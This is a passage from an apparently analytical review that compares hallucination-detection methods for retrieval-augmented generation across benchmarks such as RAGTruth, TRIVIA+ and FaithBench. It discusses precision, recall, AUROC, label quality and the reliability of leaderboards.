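The classifier was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the training part of each benchmark except Dolly. For SelfCheckGPT, they drew three samples per question and used an entailment model to look for contradictions. One version drew the samples from a small GPT-4 model, and another drew them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The LLM judge, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the passages and generated step-by-step reasoning followed by a yes-or-no verdict.

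Each cell in the next table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order. The last row shows what a program would score by flagging every answer.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.999 / 0.993 / 0.996 | 0.644 / 0.700 / 0.671 | – | 0.581 / 0.772 / 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.783 / 0.872 / 0.825 | 0.482 / 0.856 / 0.617 | 0.646 / 0.655 / 0.651 | 0.601 / 0.821 / 0.694 |
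| SelfCheckGPT (GPT) | 0.891 / 0.848 / 0.870 | 0.209 / 0.938 / 0.342 | 0.547 / 0.845 / 0.664 | 0.486 / 0.835 / 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude) | 0.880 / 0.858 / 0.869 | 0.213 / 0.919 / 0.346 | 0.567 / 0.810 / 0.667 | 0.629 / 0.728 / 0.675 |
| Flag everything | 0.50 / 1 / 0.67 | 0.18 / 1 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 1 / 0.61 | 0.35 / 1 / 0.52 |

On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT found more of the errors than the classifier or the judge, but its F1 was only slightly higher than the F1 from flagging every answer as hallucinated. That baseline is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of hallucinated answers. On Dolly, no detector's F1 was far above the baseline.

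The paper does not list false-alarm rates, but they follow from the precision P, recall R and accuracy A. A detector's wrong verdicts are its misses, p(1 − R), and its false alarms, pR(1 − P)/P. Together they make up 1 − A, so

p = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P),

false-alarm rate = [p × R(1 − P)/P] / (1 − p).

On RAGTruth, the classifier's accuracy was 0.874 and R(1 − P)/P is 0.387, where P is precision and R is recall. The share of hallucinated answers is therefore p = 0.126 / 0.687 = 0.183, and the false-alarm rate is 0.183 × 0.387 / 0.817, or about 9%. The results for all the detectors give nearly the same share of hallucinated answers, about 18% on RAGTruth and 35% on TRIVIA+, which suggests that the published figures are consistent.

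| Detector | RAGTruth false alarms | RAGTruth AUROC | TRIVIA+ false alarms | TRIVIA+ AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 9% | 0.871 | 30% | 0.777 |
| LLM judge | 21% | 0.825 | 29% | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT (GPT) | 77% | 0.584 | 47% | 0.729 |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude) | 73% | 0.586 | 23% | 0.795 |

Of 1,000 RAGTruth answers, about 182 would contain a hallucination. The classifier would catch 127 of them and wrongly flag 71 answers without one. The judge would catch 156 and wrongly flag 168. SelfCheckGPT with the GPT model would catch 171 and wrongly flag about 630.

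The 77% is partly due to the threshold. For SelfCheckGPT and the classifier, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test answers themselves. When a score barely separates good answers from bad ones, that threshold flags almost every answer. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses. The AUROC of 0.584 does not depend on the threshold, and it is still far below the other two.

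AUROC is biased against the judge here because the judge returned only yes or no, so its score comes from a single combination of recall and false alarms. Graded scores might have improved its result. The classifier also had an advantage because it was trained and tested on the same benchmark, and in RAGTruth the same six models wrote the training and test answers. The judge was not trained on the benchmark, so its result is probably a better guide to how a check would perform on a new system.

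Refining the judge's prompt did little to improve its F1 on RAGTruth. Adding three examples that the judge had previously misclassified raised F1 from 0.617 to 0.628. An automatic prompt optimiser raised recall to 96%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 36% and F1 fell to 0.538. Examples may help more when they concern the same source text as the answer being checked. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents FaithJudge, a judge that is given labelled hallucinations from other models' answers based on the same article. Its verdicts matched human judgements notably more often than those of earlier automated methods.

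### Why SelfCheckGPT did better on TRIVIA+

On TRIVIA+, SelfCheckGPT with Claude had the highest AUROC. But the test set has only 645 answers, so each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.04, and the classifier, the judge and this version of SelfCheckGPT are effectively tied.

Differences in the kinds of error probably explain much of the change. Chen and colleagues report separate detection rates for answers that contradict the passages and answers that make claims the passages do not mention. Those rates are consistent with 197 of the 224 unfaithful test answers being contradictions and only 27 making unmentioned claims. In RAGTruth, by contrast, most hallucinations are claims the passages do not mention.

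Sampling is better suited to detecting contradictions than claims the passages don't mention. If the passages give one date and the answer gives another, new samples will probably contain the correct date and conflict with the answer. If the answer adds a detail, new samples will mostly leave it out, and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT does not treat an omission as a contradiction. With the GPT model, SelfCheckGPT caught 87% of the contradictions on TRIVIA+ but 59% of the unmentioned claims. The judge's rates were 83% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance because there were so few unmentioned claims.

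The type of question may also have helped. About 42% of TRIVIA+ comes from DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or comparing facts in a passage. These usually have one short correct answer, so three answers from a strong model work almost like an answer key. This would explain why Claude's samples gave a higher AUROC than those from the smaller GPT model.

In that case, SelfCheckGPT was no longer really a self-check, because neither sampling model had written any of the RAGTruth answers, and about 69% of the TRIVIA+ answers came from Gemma and Mixtral. The test compared one model's answers with another's, so it cannot show how well samples reveal the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer.

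### Sampling from the model that wrote the answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this mismatch. It compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including RAGTruth, using new answers from four open models. Each self-check used the model that had written the answer, and self-checks that required sampling used five samples. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and the comparison excluded abstentions. The next table gives the AUROC on RAGTruth.

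| Check | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Probability that the answer is false | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

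SelfCheckGPT did better in the test by Li and colleagues than in the one by Chen and colleagues, so the choice of sampling model may have mattered. It still scored well below the 0.825 of Chen and colleagues' judge and the 0.871 of their classifier. These gaps are only a rough guide because the two studies used different answers and labels, and Li and colleagues did not test a groundedness classifier.

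Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, matched or beat SelfCheckGPT with three of the four models and nearly matched it with the fourth. Ansari and Agrahari had found perplexity much weaker on RAGTruth, but the models they used to compute it had not written the answers. Semantic entropy probably scored low because long answers rarely imply one another in full. Unless the method first splits the answers into claims, almost every sample can end up in its own group.

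The model's rating of its own answer was the least predictable check. With Qwen3 14B, it had an average AUROC of 0.74 on eight other question-answering datasets but only 0.54 on RAGTruth. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had an average of 0.72 on the eight datasets and 0.73 on RAGTruth. A self-rating that works on ordinary questions may therefore not work on answers drawn from documents.

### Checks of names and numbers

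Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested sampling methods and groundedness checks on the same three question sets: RAGTruth, HotpotQA (multi-step questions) and DelucionQA (questions about car manuals). They ran the detectors with Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The AUROC ranges below are for averages over the three question sets.

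| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement between samples | 0.64–0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among samples | 0.65–0.67 |
| RefChecker | Relations between facts in the answer, compared with the text | 0.73–0.76 |
| Ragas | Share of claims that the text supports | 0.74–0.77 |
| ReDeEP | The model's internal use of the text | 0.76–0.82 |
| Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification (EAEV) | Names, numbers and phrases, compared with the text | 0.80–0.88 |

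Ragas had a higher AUROC than SelfCheckGPT for every model and question set, by between 9.9 and 10.5 points out of 100. The gap is surprisingly even, given that the three sets contain very different questions. Another group would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the gap's exact size, but its direction agrees with the RAGTruth result of Chen and colleagues.

EAEV, the method that Jia and colleagues propose, is a groundedness classifier that generates its own training labels:

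1. It picks out the names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer and finds the pieces of retrieved text closest to each.
2. It scores each match for shared wording, similar meaning and agreement between numbers. For a number, half of the weight goes to numerical agreement. For a name, 90% goes to wording and meaning. An explicit conflict lowers the score.
3. It repeats the scoring after removing the best piece of evidence, and again after stripping out punctuation, extra spaces or symbols. It keeps the lowest result, on the theory that accidental matches will not survive such changes.
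4. It combines the scores for repeated mentions of the same entity, and the answer takes the score of its riskiest entity.
5. These scores determine which entities in a set of training answers get a tag that means "unsupported". A language model then learns to add the tags itself, and this fine-tuned model produced the results in the table.

The third step contributed most. Without it, the average AUROC with the larger Llama 2 model fell from 0.876 to 0.820. But the step also risks training the final model to classify facts as unsupported when the text mentions them only once. For example, if a library's opening hours appear in only one retrieved passage, removing that passage removes all the support for a correct answer.

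In one example from the paper, the retrieved text gives the heights of two mountains, Masherbrum at 7,821 metres and Khunyang Chhish at 7,823. The answer repeats both heights but calls Masherbrum the taller. EAEV correctly flags the answer, but it tags "Masherbrum" and "7821 m", even though the height is correct and the error is in the comparison. This suggests that the tags are less reliable than the overall verdict. On RAGTruth, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.78 for single entities and 0.82 to 0.88 for whole answers.

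### Sentence by sentence

Comparing whole answers does not show whether a detector finds the faulty sentence. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) tested several detectors on the same sentences and passages from RAGTruth. The AUROC for ranking unsupported sentences above supported ones was 0.831 for MiniCheck, 0.853 for a 14-billion-parameter LLM judge, and 0.657 for perplexity. The study included no sampling-based methods, and the models that calculated perplexity had not written the answers.

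Bouke's own detector lies between the two families. It measures how probable a sentence is to a language model with the passages and again without them:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log p(token, with passages) − log p(token, without passages)].

A small gap means the passages did little to make the sentence more likely, so the detector treats it as suspicious. Using the gap corrects perplexity's weakness with sentences that come from the model's memory. This method had an AUROC of 0.745 with a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.717 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It needs labelled examples only to choose a threshold.

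All the methods did worse on RAGBench, a collection of short answers to factual questions. The judge had an AUROC of 0.714, MiniCheck 0.647 and the gap 0.603. A model can often answer such questions from memory, so removing the passage changes little, even when the passage supports the answer. These examples also had the longest contexts, and Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of them.

In the same experiment, MiniCheck scored an AUROC of 0.831 when it received the full retrieved text in one input. When Bouke divided the text into five pieces and kept each sentence's best score, the AUROC fell to 0.792.

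Combining different kinds of evidence helped only the weaker detectors. When Bouke added the gap and related measures to an entailment model that read one piece at a time, its AUROC rose from 0.721 to 0.793. The same addition did not improve the judge, and MiniCheck's AUROC with the full text stayed at 0.832. Adding perplexity and answer length to the judge's score lowered its AUROC from 0.853 to 0.798. Bouke tried only one way of combining the scores, so a better one might avoid that loss.

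### Tests in which self-checks led

Two benchmarks from Cleanlab favour a mixed approach, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which Cleanlab sells. TLM can use any language model. It asks the model to assess an answer, samples other answers to see whether they agree, and uses the model's probabilities. TLM receives the same prompt as the RAG system, including the retrieved passages, so the model's self-assessment also covers whether those passages support the answer.

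Sardana compared TLM with HHEM, Lynx, Prometheus and an LLM judge on six sets of questions. GPT-4o-mini powered both TLM and the judge.

| Question set | Task | Most accurate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Calculations from financial reports | TLM and the LLM judge |
| FinanceBench | Simple questions about company filings | TLM and the LLM judge |
| ELI5 | Simplified explanations | Prometheus and TLM, neither very accurate |
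| PubMedQA | Questions about medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Questions about research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus and the judge |
| DROP | Counting and comparing facts | TLM, then the LLM judge |

TLM ranked in the top two on every dataset, while HHEM was never among the leaders. Lynx was tested only on FinQA and ELI5 because its training data included the other four datasets.

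These results contradict those of Chen and colleagues less than they seem to, because Sardana counts all incorrect answers as hallucinations, even faithful ones. HHEM may pass an answer that quotes the right document but gives the wrong year's profit, while a model that works out the answer again can detect the mistake.

Four of the six sets come from HaluBench, and most of its errors are artificial, which probably favours sampling. If someone changes a correct figure of 12 to 15, a capable model that answers the question again is likely to say 12, and the disagreement exposes the change. The same effect may explain why SelfCheckGPT had a higher F1 than the judge on HaluEval. Sampling may not expose a natural error, because a model that misread a passage once may misread it again.

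The benchmark also does not show which part of TLM makes it succeed. TLM and the judge used the same underlying model, so TLM's lead on CovidQA and DROP suggests that its additional signals help. But the two also use different prompts for rating an answer, and Sardana did not test TLM's parts separately. Because Cleanlab's own product came first, it is important that others can check the result. Cleanlab published the code along with its own version of the article, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

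An earlier Cleanlab benchmark, *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG* (Goh, Auner and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It compared TLM, self-evaluation, Ragas and two other tools on the four HaluBench sets, again with GPT-4o-mini. TLM did best overall on each set. Ragas came second on CovidQA, where answers usually need only a simple look-up, but was much less useful on financial documents.

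Part of Ragas's problems came from a software fault. Ragas splits an answer into statements before checking them, and when the answer was a single number, it often found no statement to check. It returned no score for 83.5% of the answers in FinanceBench, 58.9% in DROP and 21.2% in CovidQA. Goh and colleagues switched to a newer model and added a full stop to answers that lacked one, which reduced the failures to 0.1% or less on every dataset but hardly improved detection on FinanceBench. A benchmark that dropped the unscored answers would have hidden the problem, but a system in use has to handle them.

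Self-checks also came first in *HalluScan*, which compares six detectors on 600 answers from small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by agreement between five samples, at 0.638. The LLM judge and two other methods gave correct answers higher risk scores than incorrect ones.

This is weak evidence about RAG, because *HalluScan* supplies context only for questions that have it and counts incorrect answers. The AUROC also pools answers from three subjects with very different error rates. A detector can therefore get a high AUROC by scoring one subject's answers higher than another's, even if it cannot tell right from wrong answers within any subject.

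### MetaQA and MetaRAG

No published test seems to compare MetaQA or MetaRAG with a trained groundedness classifier on the same answers. The closest substitute is the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which a single groundedness prompt did much better than an adapted version of MetaQA.

MetaRAG's best F1 on the Forvia documents (0.939) can't be compared directly with the best F1 on RAGTruth in the study by Chen and colleagues (0.671), because 46% of the Forvia answers contained hallucinations, compared with 18% of the RAGTruth answers. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.63 on the Forvia set and 0.31 on RAGTruth. A useful test would run MetaRAG, a trained classifier and a single direct prompt on a public set of naturally occurring errors, using the same model for MetaRAG and the prompt.

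### Model calls per answer

The methods differ more in the number of model calls they make than in accuracy. The next table assumes a five-sentence answer with one claim per sentence and three retrieved passages.

| Method | New answers to generate | Checks to run |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM, LettuceDetect or the fine-tuned Mistral classifier | 0 | 1 |
| LLM judge on the whole answer | 0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 0 | 15, or 5 if the passages fit in one input |
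| SelfCheckGPT with 3 samples and an entailment model | 3 | 15 |
| SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples and yes-or-no questions | 20 | 100 |
| MetaQA with ten variants | 0 | 10, after writing the variants |
| MetaRAG with two variants of each kind | 0 | 20, after 11 calls to split the answer and write the variants |
| TLM | Several | At least 1 |

Some calls take more computation than others. MiniCheck's 15 checks use a small model that returns a single score, while each of MetaRAG's 20 checks uses a general language model. In a RAG system, the model must also process the retrieved passages for each new answer generated for SelfCheckGPT, unless the system can reuse that computation.

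Bouke estimated that, per sentence, the gap needed 429 billion arithmetic operations with the smallest model, MiniCheck needed 717 billion with the full text, and the 14-billion-parameter judge needed 20,376 billion, about 28 times as many as MiniCheck. The judge's AUROC was higher than MiniCheck's by 0.022 on RAGTruth, 0.093 on TofuEval (a set of meeting summaries), and 0.067 on RAGBench.

Sampling is also slow in practice. Li and colleagues found that methods that generate repeated answers took consistently longer than those that reuse information from the first answer. Jia and colleagues timed SelfCheckGPT and EAEV on 50 examples with the same 7-billion-parameter model. SelfCheckGPT took 13,349 seconds (about 267 per example), and EAEV took 1,826 (about 37 per example). Even EAEV would be too slow for a chatbot that has to check each answer before showing it, at least on the hardware and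 software they used.

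## Why do reported error rates differ so much between tests?

The same detector can do well in one test and barely beat guessing in another. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 77% on one set and 53% on another; guessing would score 50% on either. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, ranged from 83% to 66%.

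Some published results differ because precision and F1 fall when hallucinations are rarer. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, so the gaps in balanced accuracy above must come from the tests themselves.

### Errors written to order

The question-answering part of HaluEval has 20,000 examples based on HotpotQA, half of which are wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was asked to write. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier had a nearly perfect F1 on these examples, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on the natural errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+.

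The classifier probably learned to recognize deliberately wrong GPT-3.5 answers rather than to compare an answer with its source. Chen and colleagues plotted the examples using an entailment model. HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its correct answers, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the faithful ones.

The LLM judge's results support this explanation. It was not trained on HaluEval, so it could not have learned the style of the planted errors. Its AUROC was 0.815 on HaluEval, 0.825 on RAGTruth and 0.766 on TRIVIA+, so planted errors were not consistently easier for it. Its F1 did fall from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on RAGTruth, but only 18% of the RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as on HaluEval, that lower share alone would have reduced its F1 to about 0.59. The same calculation leaves the classifier's F1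 at 0.99, so the classifier did get worse at detecting hallucinations on RAGTruth.

Labels for planted errors are also less reliable, because they depend on how an answer was produced rather than on whether anyone found an error in it. GPT-3.5 may fail to write a wrong answer when asked to, and an answer labelled correct may contain a mistake. A classifier that recognises GPT-3.5's style would still match these labels.

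A test built from natural errors can still contain shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) notes that hallucinations are much more common in RAGTruth's business descriptions than in its other tasks, so superficial features of the task may correlate with the label. At RAGTruth's published rates, a program that flagged every business description and nothing else would catch 56% of the hallucinated answers with 69% precision, for an F1 of 62%. This shortcut may inflate results pooled over all three tasks, such as LettuceDetect's F1 of 79%, but it does not affect results for question answering alone.

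### Longer source texts

The source texts in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run to 94,000, while those in the question-answering part of RAGTruth have at most 2,800. Chen and colleagues grouped the TRIVIA+ results by length, and the next table gives the F1 for each group. The last row is calculated from the share of hallucinated answers at each length.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
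|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude) | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT (GPT) | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| Flag everything | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Hallucinations are less common with long texts, at 28% of answers compared with 40% for short ones, and this lowers F1 even if a detector works equally well at every length. If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its F1 would still fall by about 0.09, which is as much as it actually fell. The judge's results therefore don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that every detector gets much worse on long texts. The lower share of hallucinations explains less than half of the classifier's fall and about a third of the fall for SelfCheckGPT with Claude. These estimates assume that the test answers have the same share of hallucinations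 at each length as TRIVIA+ as a whole.

The classifier was also trained on fewer long texts, because Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of examples. SelfCheckGPT's fall may have more to do with the type of question. TRIVIA+ draws on several question sets, whose hallucination rates range from 14% for questions about Covid-19 to 50% for DROP's counting and comparison questions. If the short texts come mostly from DROP, the short group contains more of the questions that suit SelfCheckGPT. A cleaner test of length would keep the questions and answers the same and add irrelevant text to the passages.

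### Who labels the answers

Checking an answer against a long document is hard for people too. The 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ had two rounds of training, after which a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes per sentence.

Having an LLM judge label the answers is cheaper than having people do it. To measure how the choice of labels affects the results, Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors against both an LLM judge's labels and the human labels.

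| Detector | F1 with the judge's labels | F1 with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with three examples | 0.929 | 0.692 |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude) | 0.763 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.708 | 0.663 |

The labels came from a judge that was right for 75% of the answers. The two judges in the table use extended versions of its prompt, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a mistake that matches the label counts as correct. Measured against these labels, the judge with three examples was 93% accurate. A perfect detector would have scored only 75%, because it would have disagreed with every wrong label.

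Bad labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the measured F1 of the judge given three examples fell from 0.692 to 0.613. Training on noisy labels also lowered the classifier's F1, from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

Human annotators also overlook errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines RAGTruth-Enhance, the relabelled collection on which the adapted MetaQA missed 90% of the hallucinated answers. The new labels differ from the originals in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked no hallucination. Of the 3,540 newly marked passages, 39% were unsupported generalisations and 25% were errors in numbers or logic. For example, one answer went further than its source by calling a country a "common route" for people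 travelling to join an organisation.

Stricter labels can greatly change a detector's apparent recall. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page of collected benchmark results, covers the other relabelled version of RAGTruth. It lists a recall of 27% for Vectara's detector and 23% for LettuceDetect, both with precision above 90%. LettuceDetect was trained on the original RAGTruth labels, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open was partly trained on them, so both may tend to pass the kinds of statement that the original annotators passed. But SelfCheckGPT, which had no such training, had a recall of only 14%, so training can't be the whole explanation.

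Some labels differ because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues include details that are true but unsupported. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries, labels an unsupported statement "benign" if common knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it. It labels a statement "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" if it is clearly a hallucination and not benign. The next table shows how the share of hallucinated summaries changes with the definition.

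| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

The rates are high because FaithBench contains only difficult cases. Within each row, the summaries and annotators are the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when all three kinds counted.

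### Cases on which detectors disagree

Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries that were hard to classify. They ran five detectors (HHEM-2.1-Open, two other trained classifiers, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges) on summaries from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard. They kept source texts for which at least seven of the ten summaries were among those that divided the detectors most. After they removed unsuitable texts, 66 remained, each with summaries from the same ten models.

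Eleven people, most of them experts in hallucination detection, labelled the 660 summaries. In the first round they worked independently, and in some cases agreed no more often than they would have by chance. Agreement rose substantially after they discussed their differences.

The 12 detectors that Bao and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%. These scores are low partly because the test used summaries on which five detectors had disagreed. If five yes-or-no detectors split three to two over a summary, at least two of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases can't exceed 60%. But detectors not used in the selection also did badly, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 58% and three versions of MiniCheck scoring 51% to 55%. Either the summaries are difficult for most methods, or these detectors have the same weaknesses as the original five.

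The method also leaves out summaries that all the detectors agree on, including any that they all get wrong. FaithBench is therefore useful for comparing detectors on difficult cases, but not for estimating how often they fail on ordinary ones.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows how much lower detectors score on FaithBench than on most other test sets. The scores are balanced accuracies for judgments of whole summaries.

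| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 77% | 64% | 69% | 53% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80% | 79% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82% | 83% | 76% | 66% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82% | 80% | 69% | 69% |

These FaithBench scores are for an easier version of the task, which leaves out the benign and questionable summaries. With one prompt that both papers used, GPT-4o scored 63% on this version and 56% in the original test by Bao and colleagues.

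Scores also depend on whether a detector checks a summary as a whole or claim by claim. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 67% on FaithBench when another model first split each summary into claims. On AggreFact, splitting lowered its score from 77% to 73%. Whole-summary checking was at a particular disadvantage on FaithBench because HHEM's judgments of whole summaries had helped to select the cases.

FaithJudge raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84% by including human annotations of an article's other nine summaries in the prompt. It caught 322 of 396 unwanted cases, or 81%, and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent summaries, or 13%. Recall rose as the prompt included more examples, while the false-alarm rate increased only slightly.

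This is a good way to compare models on a fixed set of articles. It is much less practical for a working RAG system, where someone would first have to collect and annotate several answers to each new question.

### The models that wrote the answers

Most of the answers in these tests come from models released in 2023 and 2024.

| Test set | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | GPT-3.5 for the incorrect answers |
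| RAGTruth | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their June 2023 versions, Llama 2, Mistral 7B |
| Dolly | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, InstructGPT, Claude 2, Llama 2, Falcon, Alpaca |
| TRIVIA+ | Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model from 2024 |
| FaithBench | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Phi-3, Command-R, Mistral 7B |

Papers from 2026 still rely on these answers. Jia and colleagues tested on RAGTruth in September, as did *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a detector that labels individual tokens. According to *CORTEX*, RAGTruth is the only public RAG benchmark with human labels detailed enough to test such a detector. *CORTEX* also uses HalluRAG, but GPT-4o produced those labels, so they carry the risks of any labels made by a model judge. Li and colleagues generated newer answers for *OpenHalDet*, but only from open models with at most 14 billion parameters.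 None of these results directly shows how well detectors work on answers from the leading models of 2026.

Better models tend to hallucinate less. In TRIVIA+, 18% of the commercial model's answers were unfaithful, compared with 41% for Gemma and 43% for Mixtral. That difference alone would lower a detector's precision on the commercial model's answers.

A detector may also work less well on some models' errors than on others'. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on RAGTruth's question-answering data. The method turns the question, each retrieved passage and each sentence of the answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It links the question to a passage, a passage to an answer sentence, or two passages to each other if their vectors have a similarity of at least 0.4. The score combines four measures:

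score = (coverage + support density + connectivity − isolation) / 3.

Coverage is the share of answer sentences with a link to at least one passage, and isolation is the share with none. Support density is the average share of passages linked to each sentence. Connectivity is the share of sentences connected to the question by a chain of links. A faithful answer should get a higher score than a hallucinated one.

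The table below gives the average score of the faithful answers minus the average score of the hallucinated ones, so a positive number means the method works as intended.

| Model that wrote the answers | Similarity threshold 0.4 | Similarity threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.016 | +0.037 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.029 | +0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.010 | +0.094 |
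| GPT-3.5 | −0.008 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | −0.038 | +0.019 |

At the threshold of 0.4, the differences are positive for the three Llama models and negative for the others. According to Shen, this is because Llama 2's unsupported claims tend to use different words from the passages, while the GPT models closely follow the passages' wording even when they add something unsupported. For example, a Llama 2 answer mentioned a SIM card that appeared in none of the passages, and it received the lowest possible score. A GPT-4 answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard added an unsupported step in wording similar to the passages, and it received a perfect 1.00.

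The examples are plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. The difference was positive for all six models at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. The differences at 0.4 are very small, and GPT-4's figure is based on few errors. At its overall hallucination rate of 4.4%, about six of the 146 answers in its test portion would be hallucinated.

Shen also reversed the scores for GPT and Mistral answers before pooling all the models, which raised the AUROC from 0.556 to 0.669. Yet the AUROC was only 0.524 among the Llama answers and 0.509 among the others. Almost all of the gain must therefore come from separating the Llama answers from the others, which raises the pooled AUROC because the Llama answers contain more hallucinations.

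Self-rating is a clearer example of a method whose results depend on the model. In the RAGTruth test by Li and colleagues, it worked fairly well for Llama 3.1 8B but barely beat guessing for Qwen3 14B. Shen's recommendation to report results separately for each model is therefore sound, even if the reversal turns out to depend on the threshold.

### Leaderboards that use detectors

Hallucination leaderboards use a detector or judge to rank the models that write answers, so its errors affect every published rate. If π is the true share of hallucinated answers,

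measured rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

The hypothetical detector from the first section has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It would flag 11% of answers from a model that hallucinates in 2% of its answers and 17% from a model that hallucinates in 10%, so a fivefold difference in true rates would appear as a factor of about 1.5.

Vectara asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and checks the summaries with its commercial version of HHEM. A summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and refusals don't count against a model. When Vectara launched this version of the test, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

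Error rates on Vectara's new leaderboard were generally higher than on the previous one, and higher for long or complex articles than for short or simple ones. Vectara attributes the higher rates to the more difficult articles. Some of the difference may come from HHEM, if it makes more false alarms on such texts.

The choice of detector also affects how models rank. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs. FaithJudge ordered six of these pairs differently from the human annotators, while Vectara's earlier leaderboard, which used HHEM-2.1-Open, ordered 16 differently.

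FACTS Grounding, Google's benchmark of long answers based on supplied documents, relies on LLM judges. The original version used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to limit the effect of any judge favouring its own answers. It had 1,719 examples, and the highest score at launch was 83.6%, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version of the FACTS Grounding benchmark with improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, at 74.2%. Google reported 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently on the original version (LLM Stats, *FACTS Grounding*). The two models may differ slightly, but the new judges are probably a major reason for the drop.

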